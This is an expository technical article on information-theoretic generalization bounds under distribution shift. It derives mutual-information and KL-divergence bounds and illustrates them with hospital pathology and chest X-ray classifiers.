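# Information-theoretic generalization bounds under distribution shift and transfer

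## What a generalization bound promises, and what changes under distribution shift

A generalization bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on the data it learned from. Classical bounds assume that the new data come from the same probability distribution as the training data. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when the model is used in a different place, period or population. Information-theoretic bounds express the limit in terms of the mutual information between the training data and the trained model. Under shift, they also include a divergence between the training distribution and the new one.

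A standard example of distribution shift is a pathology classifier, which predicts whether a tissue image contains tumor, being used at a new hospital. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe one whose accuracy was 96.8% on its training hospitals and 96.6% on validation data from the same distribution, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two new hospitals. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had found the same pattern on an earlier benchmark, Camelyon17-WILDS, where accuracy was 93.2% within the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one.

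The drop is sometimes smaller. Among the six radiology studies in the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, one system lost about a point of accuracy in new hospitals (92.3% to 91.1%). Another kept its sensitivity, but its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found significantly worse results outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons. One of their external test sets held only 39 pneumonia cases, so the two comparisons without a significant drop are weak evidence of safety.

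The validation score of 0.966 was a fair description of the training hospitals. What could the developer have promised about the others?

### Loss, risk and the two gaps

Write z for one data point, here an image x with its label y, and w for the parameters of a model. The loss ℓ(w,z) scores the model's error on that point. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is one minus the accuracy. The risk of a model is its expected loss under a stated distribution. With P for the training distribution and Q for the deployment distribution:

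R_P(w) = E[ℓ(w,Z)] with Z from P

R_Q(w) = E[ℓ(w,Z)] with Z from Q

The developer cannot observe either risk directly, but has a training sample S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) of n independent draws from P and the average loss on it, L_S(w).

Training also involves chance, since the initial weights and the order of the data are usually random. The theory therefore treats a learning algorithm as a randomized map that takes S and draws parameters W from a distribution that depends on S. A deterministic algorithm is a special case.

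Two gaps matter under shift. The generalization gap under shift is E[R_Q(W) − L_S(W)], the distance from the number the developer has to the number the hospital cares about. The shift gap is E[R_Q(W) − R_P(W)], which has no sampling error in it. (Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call them the population-empirical and the population-population gap.) A simple identity connects them:

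R_Q(W) − L_S(W) = [R_P(W) − L_S(W)] + [R_Q(W) − R_P(W)]

For the tumor classifier, we take 0.032 as the training loss, 0.034 as an estimate of R_P and 0.327 as an estimate of R_Q at the worse hospital. The first bracket is then 0.002 and the second 0.293. Even a tight bound on the first bracket alone therefore leaves out nearly all of the gap between the training loss and R_Q.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that Camelyon17-WILDS has 302,436 training patches, cut from 30 slides at three hospitals, and 33,560 in-distribution test patches from the same 30 slides. The in-distribution score therefore measures performance on new patches from slides used in training. Strictly, P is the distribution of patches on those slides, so a new patient at a training hospital already lies outside it. Part of the drop that appears to come from the change of hospital may come from the change of slides.

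Koh and colleagues also warn that the images in Q may simply be harder, so that even a model trained on Q would do worse there than the original model does on P. They prefer to check this by training on a mixture of both distributions and testing on Q, but for Camelyon17 they compare only the original model's performance on P and Q. The cause of the gap doesn't affect the guarantee, because patients at the new hospital face the risk R_Q either way, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to collect training data there.

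### Two bounds for an unchanged distribution

Researchers have long studied the first bracket, R_P − L_S, and two of their approaches recur in work on distribution shift. Both formalize the idea that a model cannot overfit its training sample much if it depends little on the particular sample drawn.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, asked how far the loss can move when one training example disappears. An algorithm A has uniform stability β if, for every sample S, every example i in it and every point z,

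|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_{S without i}, z)| ≤ β.

For a loss between 0 and M, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R_P ≤ L_S + 2β + (4nβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The proof replaces one training example with a fresh draw from P. By symmetry, the expected difference between risk and training loss equals the expected change in the loss at a training point when that point is replaced, which is at most 2β. The same replacement changes R_P − L_S by at most 4β + M/n. The square-root term then follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent variables is likely to be from its mean when changing any one variable has only a small effect. The bound is tight when β falls in proportion to 1/n, because 4nβ then stays constant.

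This fails under the 0–1 loss because an answer is either right or wrong, so β can only be 0 or 1, and β = 0 means that the algorithm always returns the same classifier. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use the classifier's real-valued score and a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the score moves to the correct side of the boundary. With this loss, a support vector machine, which trades training error against a penalty of weight λ on the size of the solution, has β of order 1/(λn). For 302,436 independent examples, a kernel bounded by 1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives an allowance above the smoothed training error of 0.007 for λ = 1, 0.047 for λ = 0.1 and 0.45 for λ = 0.01. A heavier penalty makes the algorithm more stable but usually raises the training error.

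Mutual information replaces uniform stability's worst case over all possible samples with an average under the actual distribution. I(W;S) measures how much information the trained parameters W contain about the sample S, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and is zero when W does not depend on S. It is a KL divergence D(A‖B), which is the expected log ratio of A to B under A. Here A is the joint distribution of W and S, and B is the distribution they would have if they were independent.

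The bound began as a result about data analysis. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) considered an analyst who computes many statistics and chooses which to report after seeing them, such as the strongest of 2,000 correlations between genes and weight loss. They bounded the average bias of the reported figure using the mutual information between the choice and the statistics. When the analyst reports the largest of m independent Gaussian variables, the bound approaches equality as m grows. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky (2017) extended the result to learning algorithms with infinitely many possible outputs.

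Their theorem needs a condition on the tails of the loss. A random variable U is r-sub-Gaussian if log E[exp(t(U − E[U]))] ≤ t²r²/2 for every real t, which holds its tails to those of a normal variable with standard deviation r. Any loss between a and b qualifies with r = (b − a)/2, so the 0–1 loss has r = 1/2. If ℓ(w,Z) is r-sub-Gaussian under P for every w, then

|E[R_P(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2r² I(W;S) / n).

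The derivation is short. For any function g, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives E_A[g] ≤ D(A‖B) + log E_B[exp(g)]. Take A and B as above and set g = t(R_P(w) − L_S(w)). If S and W were independent, g would have mean zero, and averaging n independent losses would shrink the sub-Gaussian parameter to r/√n, so the log term is at most t²r²/2n. This leaves

t · E[R_P(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ I(W;S) + t²r²/2n

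for every positive t. Dividing by t and choosing the best t produces the theorem, and negative t handles the other sign.

Suppose a hospital group has 100 already trained tumor classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on the 302,436 Camelyon17 patches. The choice carries at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats of information about the patches, so the bound is √(2 × 0.25 × 4.61 / 302,436) ≈ 0.003. On average, the chosen classifier's error rate on these patches understates its error rate on new patches from the same distribution by at most 0.3 percentage points.

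That calculation assumes the patches are independent, but patches from one slide share a patient and a scanner. With the 30 slides as the independent units, the same formula gives 0.28, about a hundred times the earlier value. The theorem doesn't determine which n is right, so whoever issues the guarantee has to justify the choice.

The mutual-information bound holds on average over samples and training runs, while the stability bound holds with high probability over samples. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that information-theoretic generalization bounds offer no usable measure of uncertainty for an individual input. These bounds also require I(W;S) to be finite and preferably small, so later work, including *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), uses a refinement that measures the information about each example separately.

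### Why both bounds stop at the training distribution

Both proofs use P twice, once for the training data and once for the test data. In the stability proof, the replacement example must come from the same distribution as the one it replaces, or the two are not interchangeable. In the mutual-information proof, g has mean zero under independence only because the average loss on a fresh sample from P has mean R_P(W). Replacing R_P(W) with R_Q(W) leaves a difference that no value of I(W;S) can remove.

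Suppose an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same tumor classifier. Then I(W;S) = 0 and β = 0, and the expected gap between R_P and the training loss is exactly zero. The classifier's error rate may still be 30 percentage points higher at the next hospital. Both theorems still hold, but they bound the gap only for the original hospital. A bound on R_Q needs an additional penalty for the mismatch between P and Q, which Liu and colleagues note that earlier work measures by KL divergence, total variation or Wasserstein distance.

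### Three ways to measure the distance from P to Q

A variable with two outcomes can show how these measures differ. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Let P and Q be these two label distributions.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Value if Q had no pneumonia at all |
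|---|---|---|---|
| D(P‖Q) | 0.342 ln(0.342/0.012) + 0.658 ln(0.658/0.988) | 0.88 nats | infinite |
| D(Q‖P) | 0.012 ln(0.012/0.342) + 0.988 ln(0.988/0.658) | 0.36 nats | 0.42 nats |
| Total variation | 0.342 − 0.012 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Wasserstein distance, outcomes one unit apart | 0.33 × 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and it is infinite when the first puts mass where the second has none. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It is the only one of these measures that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If the two labels were ten units apart, it would be 3.3, and the rest of the table would not change.

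Comparing only the labels can miss differences in the images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognize the hospital from the X-ray alone, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It therefore answered "NIH" on more than 99.9% of the NIH images and less than 0.1% of the Mount Sinai images, so the total variation between the two image distributions is about 0.999 or more, close to its maximum of 1.

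Pneumonia detection degraded far less than one might expect from that figure. The Mount Sinai model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. In the tumor data, by contrast, all the Camelyon17-WILDS sets have equal numbers of tumor and non-tumor patches, so the total variation between their label distributions is zero, but accuracy still drops by more than 20 points. This can happen because a divergence is informative only about the variables it covers, which here are the labels.

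### What can change between hospitals

The joint distribution of input and label factors as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and each of the usual types of shift changes one of these factors.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. A new scanner that renders the same tissue in different colors causes covariate shift if the image still determines the diagnosis equally well. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, as when a hospital sees more tumors of the same kind. A change in the probability of each label given the input is often called concept shift. For example, two pathologists with different thresholds can label an identical patch differently. Hospitals differ in prevalence, scanners and coding practice (reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence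 in Healthcare*), so several of these shifts usually occur together.

Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to calculate with, because the error rate within each class stays fixed and R_Q is those rates reweighted by the new class proportions. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses this in a bound with one term for the change in each class's share times the error on that class, and another for the change in features. At the threshold where the Mount Sinai model catches 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 43.2% of the rest, its accuracy would be about 0.61 at a prevalence of 34.2% and 0.44 at 1.2%, with no change in the X-rays within either class.

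The actual change at NIH went beyond label shift. Pure label shift would have left the AUC the same, since the AUC compares random members of the two classes and does not depend on how common each class is. Instead, the AUC fell, and the share of healthy patients cleared at 95% sensitivity fell from 43.2% to 17.5%. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold at each site to reach that sensitivity, so their published accuracies describe a different classifier at each hospital and cannot be used as R_P and R_Q. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, which changes the inputs. The text-processing system that labeled them also counted a scan as positive when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which changes the label given the input.

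The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of change in the label given the input is ill-defined when P and Q cover different regions of input space. If the new scanner produces colors that never occur under P, then P doesn't define label probabilities for those images, so they can't be compared with the probabilities under Q. Chen and Xia instead pair each input from one distribution mostly with nearby inputs from the other and compare labels within pairs.

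### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for the new hospital must bound both the training term, which measures how much the model depends on its sample, and the shift term, which measures how far Q lies from P. It must also include the assumptions under which their sum limits R_Q. For the tumor classifier, the training term might be 0.003 or 0.28, depending on whether patches or slides count as independent. More training data shrinks this term but not the shift term, which must be roughly 0.29 or more for the bound to hold at the worse hospital. That leaves little room, because a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5 with balanced classes. A limit above 0.5 would be vacuous in practice, meaning that the hospital would learn nothing from it.

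The assumptions a guarantee needs depend on what data are available from Q. Often the new hospital has images that no pathologist has labeled. Chen and Xia use the standard term, domain adaptation, for problems where target data are accessible. Unlabeled images can be used to estimate how much the distribution of inputs has changed, but not how the distribution of labels given inputs has changed, so the guarantee needs an assumption about the latter.

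Sometimes a pathologist can label a small number of cases from the target population. The developer can then estimate R_Q directly, but it is hard to get a precise estimate from so few cases. Vadlamani and colleagues study this setting. They combine a few labeled target cases with many unlabeled ones and a model from elsewhere, and use the labeled cases to correct the model's predictions.

A vendor who must give a guarantee before the hospital installs the system has no data from Q. This problem is called domain generalization. The guarantee can only cover a set of possible deployment distributions, such as all those within a stated distance of P, and someone has to justify that distance without data from the hospital.

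## Deriving the bound: mutual information plus a divergence

A vendor with training data from P and nothing from Q can still write down a limit on R_Q, because one inequality yields both the training term and the shift term. The result comes from Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*. Its extended version, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022), contains the full proof. Both versions also cover training on a mixture of labeled data from P and Q, but the vendor's case is training on P alone. If the loss is r-sub-Gaussian when a trained model meets an independent point from Q, then

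|E[R_Q(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2r²(I(W;S)/n + D(P‖Q))).

When P and Q are the same distribution, the divergence is zero and this is Xu and Raginsky's bound.

### The proof

Xu and Raginsky's proof treats the whole sample at once. Wu and colleagues instead take one training point at a time, a technique they borrow from Bu, Zou and Veeravalli. The gap is an average over the training points,

E[R_Q(W) − L_S(W)] = (1/n) Σ E[R_Q(W) − ℓ(W,Zᵢ)],

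so it is enough to bound the term for a single point Zᵢ.

The derivation again uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, E_A[g] ≤ D(A‖B) + log E_B[exp(g)], which holds with equality for the best choice of g. It bounds an expectation under an inconvenient distribution A using an expectation under a convenient distribution B and the divergence between the two.

Let A be the joint distribution of W and Zᵢ, which describes a model and a point it was trained on. Let B be the distribution of W paired with an independent point from Q, which describes a finished model and a new patient. The mean loss under B is E[R_Q(W)]. For a positive number t, choose

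g(w,z) = t(E[R_Q(W)] − ℓ(w,z)).

Under A, the expectation of g is t times the term we want to bound. Under B, g has mean zero, so the sub-Gaussian condition limits the log term to t²r²/2. This leaves

t · E[R_Q(W) − ℓ(W,Zᵢ)] ≤ D(A‖B) + t²r²/2.

So far the only departure from the proof for an unchanged distribution is that B contains a point from Q where it used to contain data from P. The cost of that change sits inside D(A‖B). Writing p and q for the densities, the ratio of A to B factors as

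p(w,z) / (p(w)q(z)) = [p(w,z) / (p(w)p(z))] × [p(z) / q(z)].

Taking logarithms and averaging under A turns the product into a sum:

D(A‖B) = I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q).

This step is an equality, so it does not loosen the bound. The divergence D(P‖Q) does not depend on W, because Zᵢ is drawn from P regardless of the algorithm.

It remains to choose t. Write K for I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q). After division by t, the right-hand side is K/t + tr²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/r, where it equals √(2r²K). Averaging over the training points gives

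E[R_Q(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2r²(I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q))).

The compact form follows in two more steps. First, the square root is concave, so by Jensen's inequality an average of roots is at most the root of the average. Second, the training points are independent, so by the chain rule for mutual information the values I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S). As before, negative t covers the other sign.

Only I(W;S)/n can fall as the sample grows. D(P‖Q) is a property of the two hospitals, and Wu and colleagues point out that it does not vanish as n goes to infinity. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (2025) finds the same pair of terms when many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

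The tumor classifier's shift gap at the worse hospital was about 0.293. For a fixed classifier I(W;S) is zero, and for the 0–1 loss r is 1/2, so the theorem bounds the shift gap by √(D(P‖Q)/2). D(P‖Q) must therefore be at least 2 × 0.293² ≈ 0.17 nats. If the hospital group again picks one of 100 trained classifiers, I(W;S) is at most 4.61 nats. With D(P‖Q) at its minimum, the bound on the gap is then 0.40 if the 30 slides are treated as the independent units, and 0.293 if all 302,436 patches are. The second bound is almost entirely the shift term.

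Keeping both quantities under one root also tightens the bound. Bounding the sampling error and the shift gap separately and adding the results would give 0.28 + 0.29 = 0.57 for the 30 slides.

### A case with an exact answer

Wu and colleagues test the bound on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The training data come from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the deployment data from one with mean m′ and the same σ. The algorithm estimates the mean with the sample average W, and the loss is the squared error (w − z)².

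Let σ = 1, let the means lie 0.5 apart and let n = 100. The divergence is (m − m′)²/2σ² = 0.125 nats. The expected training loss is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. The expected risk under Q is 1.26, the sum of 1 from the variance of the new data, 0.01 from the error of the estimate and 0.25 from the squared distance between the means. The exact gap is therefore 0.27.

The compact form of the bound is useless here because the sample average is an exact function of continuous data, which makes I(W;S) infinite. The form that takes one point at a time still works because a single observation carries little information about the average of 100, with I(W;Zᵢ) = ½ ln(100/99) ≈ 0.005 nats.

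Under B the loss is the square of a normal variable, so its upper tail is not sub-Gaussian, and the expectation of exp(tℓ) is infinite once t reaches about 1/2. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call the loss sub-Gaussian. Their calculation is still valid because an upper limit on R_Q − L_S uses only positive t in g, and hence exp(−tℓ), which depends on the lower tail. That tail is short because a squared error cannot fall below zero, and the sub-Gaussian condition holds there with r² = 3.05. Liu and colleagues state their general theorem with a one-sided condition of this kind, and *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) does the same in its review of earlier results. For sub-gamma tails, which are somewhat heavier, Liu and colleagues add a term proportional to K outside the root.

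Putting the numbers in gives

√(2 × 3.05 × (0.005 + 0.125)) ≈ 0.89,

more than three times the true gap of 0.27. Using the exact exponential moment of the loss in place of the quadratic limit t²r²/2 would lower the figure only to about 0.70. The 2020 version of the paper arrives at a much closer value for this example, which would be 0.39 here. But its working replaces the right-hand side of the bound with something smaller, so that value does not follow from the theorem.

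Most of the slack comes from the square root. As n grows, the true gap approaches 2D and the bound approaches √(4D + 16D²), where D stands for D(P‖Q) and σ is still 1.

| Distance between means | D(P‖Q) in nats | True gap, large n | Bound, large n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.071 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.4 |

For small shifts, the bound scales with the square root of the divergence, while the quantity it bounds scales with the divergence itself. The bound is therefore loosest, in relative terms, when the new hospital is almost the same as the old one.

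The bound needs the square root for some losses. If the loss were z itself, moving from P to Q could raise its mean by 0.5, and the bound on the shift gap, √(2 × 1 × 0.125), is also 0.5. With squared error, the trained model sits near the minimum of the risk under P, where the risk curve is flat, so a small shift raises the risk only in proportion to the square of the distance moved. The theorem has to cover both losses and doesn't use the shape of the risk curve.

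### Removing the root

To exploit that flatness, Wu and colleagues (2022) assume something more about the loss. Let w* be the parameters with the lowest risk under Q. The excess risk of a model is how far its risk exceeds R_Q(w*), and the excess loss ℓ(w,z) − ℓ(w*,z) is the same comparison at one point. The (η,c)-central condition, for some η > 0 and some c between 0 and 1, is

log E_B[exp(−η(ℓ(W,Z) − ℓ(w*,Z)))] ≤ −cη · E_B[ℓ(W,Z) − ℓ(w*,Z)].

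By Jensen's inequality, the left side is at least −η times the expected excess loss. The condition requires it to be at most c times that lower bound. Roughly, the trained model may have lower loss than w* on individual points, but much lower loss must be exponentially rare.

The proof again uses Donsker–Varadhan with the same A and B, this time with g equal to −η times the excess loss. Where the earlier proof had t²r²/2, the condition supplies a negative term proportional to the excess risk itself. Moving that term to the left and averaging over the training points gives

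E[R_Q(W)] − R_Q(w*) ≤ (1/cη) · (1/n) Σ (I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q)) + (1/c) · E[L_S(W) − L_S(w*)].

No square root appears because η stays fixed and there is no quadratic term to balance. If the algorithm minimizes the training loss, the last expectation is at most zero. If each I(W;Zᵢ) also falls like 1/n, the training term falls like 1/n instead of the 1/√n in the earlier bound. Learning theorists call this a fast rate. Weaker versions of the condition give bounds with the mutual information raised to a power between 1/2 and 1.

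In the Gaussian example with η = 1/4, the condition holds for c just under 1/2. The true excess risk is 0.26 and the new bound is 0.52, and the bound is also twice the true value at any smaller distance. The earlier theorem gives no finite bound on excess risk here, because Wu and colleagues have to add the largest difference between R_P and R_Q over all w to turn a bound on the generalization gap into one on excess risk. That difference is infinite when w can be any real number.

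The improved bound is harder to use for a guarantee because its condition involves losses under Q and a comparison with w*, the best model for a hospital from which the vendor has no data. One can check the condition on paper in the Gaussian example, where both distributions are known, but for a tumor classifier it would be another assumption. The result also limits only the excess risk relative to R_Q(w*), which can be small even if every available model does badly at the new hospital. The bound still includes D(P‖Q), multiplied by 1/(cη), which is about 8 here.

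### Which way round the divergence goes

The proof produces D(P‖Q) rather than D(Q‖P) because the training data, which come from P, are part of A. D(P‖Q) is finite only if Q gives some probability to everything that can occur under P. The proof also needs a tail condition on losses under Q, the unseen distribution. An error rate always satisfies this condition because each loss is 0 or 1. For an unbounded loss, such as the log loss used to train most classifiers, the vendor would have to assume that extreme losses at the new hospital are rare.

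Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derive the other direction. For a fixed model w, they put Q in the place of A and P in the place of B. If the loss is r-sub-Gaussian under P for every w, then

|R_Q(w) − R_P(w)| ≤ √(2r² D(Q‖P)).

The tail condition now applies to the distribution the developer has data from. But D(Q‖P) is infinite if deployment includes anything that has zero probability under P, and the guarantee is often meant for that situation.

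The swap also makes the upper bound on R_Q depend on the upper tail of the loss instead of the lower tail, because the bound now uses the expectation of exp(tℓ) under P. In the Gaussian example, both divergences equal 0.125 nats, but the swapped bound does not apply because the upper tail of the squared error is not sub-Gaussian.

For a loss between 0 and M both tail conditions hold automatically, and Wang and Mao take whichever divergence is smaller:

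|R_Q(w) − R_P(w)| ≤ M √(min{D(P‖Q), D(Q‖P)} / 2).

The direction of the divergence can change the bound considerably. Suppose Mount Sinai and NIH differed only in how common pneumonia is. Between their labels, D(P‖Q) would be 0.88 nats and D(Q‖P) would be 0.36, which would limit the change in error rate to 0.66 and 0.43 respectively. The error rate could actually change by at most 0.33, the total variation distance. If the new hospital had no pneumonia at all, D(P‖Q) would be infinite, even though the training data would include every kind of patient seen there. D(Q‖P) would still give a limit of 0.46.

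When the divergence includes the images, the bound is vacuous in both directions. Zech and colleagues' network told the two hospitals' X-rays apart almost without error. Processing data cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the hospitals' image distributions is at least the divergence between the distributions of the network's answers. The network's error rates give a value for the latter of about 7.5 nats in one direction and 8.3 in the other. Even the smaller value gives a limit of 1.9 on a difference that cannot exceed 1.

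Differences in labeling can make the KL divergence infinite in both directions. Wu and colleagues consider the case where labels are a fixed function of the input in each distribution. If two pathologists are each perfectly consistent but disagree about which images show a tumor, some image–label pairs occur only under P and others only under Q. The KL bound then gives no information, even if the disputed images are rare. For such cases, Wu and colleagues also prove versions of the bound with total variation and Wasserstein distance.

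### From an average to the model in hand

The results so far bound an expectation over training samples and training runs, but the hospital installs one model from one run on one sample. Suppose an algorithm returns a fixed classifier 99 times in 100, and otherwise returns a lookup table that is perfect on its training data and wrong on everything else. Even with no shift, a hospital that receives the lookup table has a gap of 1, although the algorithm's expected gap is only 0.01.

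Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, obtain both kinds of guarantee from one inequality. Their result has no shift, so it concerns R_P. The information density ι(W,S) is the log ratio between the joint distribution of W and S and the distribution they would have if independent. Its expectation is I(W;S), but it has a value for each individual run. For any fixed λ,

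E[exp(λ(R_P(W) − L_S(W)) − λ²r²/2n − ι(W,S))] ≤ 1.

Moving the expectation inside the exponential and choosing the best λ recovers Xu and Raginsky's bound. For a single run, Markov's inequality does the work: a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the run together,

R_P(W) − L_S(W) ≤ (ι(W,S) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λr²/2n.

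The shift gap is easy to add, because Wang and Mao's limit holds for every w and therefore for the one the vendor ships. For a loss between 0 and M, with r = M/2, the guarantee for one run is

R_Q(W) ≤ L_S(W) + (ι(W,S) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λM²/8n + M √(min{D(P‖Q), D(Q‖P)} / 2).

Such a guarantee is valid only if the vendor fixes λ before seeing the data, because the inequality holds for one λ at a time. Hellström and Durisi's shorter square-root formulas for single runs rely on choosing λ after seeing the data, which this argument does not allow. The guarantee also involves ι(W,S), which depends on the distribution of W over all possible samples. That distribution is unknown, but Hellström and Durisi note that any distribution fixed without looking at the sample, called a prior, can replace it.

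For the choice among 100 tumor classifiers, if the prior gives each one probability 1/100, the information density is ln 100 = 4.61 whichever classifier is selected, so the best λ is known in advance. At 95% confidence, the limit on R_P − L_S for the selected classifier is 0.0035 if patches are independent and 0.36 if only slides are. The corresponding limits for the average over runs are 0.0028 and 0.28, so bounding the selected classifier's own gap raises the limit only a little in this case. With slides as the units, though, adding a shift term of at least 0.29 brings the limit on the error rate at the worse hospital above 0.65, which is higher than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

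A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") lies between the two. It holds with high probability over the sample but averages over the randomness of training on that sample. The KL divergence from the distribution of W given S to the prior replaces ι(W,S). The bound suits a system that draws a fresh model for each use. A hospital that runs the same installed model every day needs the single-run form, which Hellström and Durisi call single-draw.

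A good single-run guarantee requires knowing more than the mutual information. The earlier bounds of this type that Hellström and Durisi review grow like 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence, while ln(1/δ) is only 3. The difference depends on how much the information density varies from run to run. *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (Hellström and Durisi, 2020) and its longer companion weaken the dependence on δ by controlling higher moments of that variation. In one of the longer paper's bounds, the spread is multiplied at 95% confidence by 40 for the first moment, 6.3 for the second and 2.5 for the fourth. The spread grows with the order of the moment, so using a higher moment improves the bound only if extreme values of the information density are rare.

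## Bounding the part that comes from training

A developer can calculate the information density for a choice among 100 classifiers, but rarely for a neural network trained from scratch. A simpler way to bound R_P for one finished model is to hold out some data from P during training and measure the model's loss on them.

### A held-out sample

Suppose the developer sets aside m independent points from P and uses them neither to train the model nor to choose it. Let L_V(w) be the average loss of the finished model w on these points. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded independent variables is likely to fall from its mean. For a loss between 0 and 1, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

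R_P(w) ≤ L_V(w) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012. Wang and Mao's limit on the shift gap holds for every w, so the developer can simply add it:

R_Q(w) ≤ L_V(w) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) + √(min{D(P‖Q), D(Q‖P)} / 2).

Only the last term is still unknown. The margin does not depend on the number of parameters, the length of training or I(W;S), and it applies to the model the hospital will install. On average over draws of the held-out sample, L_V(w) equals R_P(w) exactly, so a guarantee in expectation needs no margin. Even 0.012 is larger than necessary for an accurate classifier. If the model makes 340 errors on the 10,000 points, the exact binomial upper limit is about 0.003 above the observed error rate.

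The held-out points must be independent, so it again matters whether the developer counts patches or slides. Camelyon17-WILDS has 33,560 validation patches from the training hospitals, enough for a margin of 0.007 if they count as independent and played no part in choosing the model. A developer who instead sets aside 10 of the 30 slides, and counts slides, gets a margin of 0.39. Using the same held-out points repeatedly also widens the margin. Choosing the best of 100 models on the same 10,000 points replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which raises the margin to 0.019.

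The held-out test is therefore usually the better choice for one finished model with plenty of data. Bounds that depend on the algorithm are useful when data are too scarce to hold back, or when the developer wants to assess a training procedure before running it. They also indicate which features of training increase the gap, which a held-out loss does not show.

### Noisy gradient descent

For most training procedures nobody can compute I(W;S), but deliberately added noise makes it possible to bound it. In the algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyze, step t is

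W_t = W_{t−1} − ηG_t + N_t.

Here η is the learning rate and G_t is the gradient of the training loss, with length at most K. N_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. When the gradient comes from random batches of examples, the method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

The information that one step adds is the entropy of W_t when only the previous parameters are known, minus its entropy when the sample is known too. Entropy here means differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous variable is. Knowing the sample does not reveal the noise, so the entropy being subtracted is at least that of the noise, (d/2) ln(2πeσ²). The entropy given only the previous parameters has an upper limit. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the gradient, so the mean squared length of the whole step is at most η²K² + dσ². Among all variables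 with that mean squared length, a Gaussian has the largest entropy, (d/2) ln(2πe(η²K² + dσ²)/d). Subtracting gives

I(W_t;S | W_{t−1}) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + η²K²/(dσ²)).

The final parameters are the last point on the path W₁, …, W_T, so they contain no more information about S than the whole path does. By the chain rule, the information in the path is a sum of one term per step, and each term obeys the limit above. If the initial parameters are independent of S,

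I(W_T;S) ≤ (Td/2) ln(1 + η²K²/(dσ²)).

A developer who starts from a model already trained on the same sample has to add the information in that model.

This limit replaces I(W;S) in the basic theorem, under the square root and next to D(P‖Q). Wu and colleagues' Theorem 3 also covers training on some labeled data from Q. In the term for those data, the 2020 and 2022 versions both appear to print the information outside the root. Their derivation puts it inside, because it applies Jensen's inequality to an average of √I(W;Zᵢ). For 500 nats, the difference is a factor of 22. The term for data from P is correct as printed.

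Take a model with d = 10⁶ parameters, η = 0.01, K = 1, T = 1,000 steps, n = 50,000 independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. The bound then depends on how much noise the developer will accept:

| σ | Length of noise ÷ longest gradient step | Limit on I(W;S) in nats | Training term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.71 |
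| 0.00001 | 1 | 347 million | 59 |

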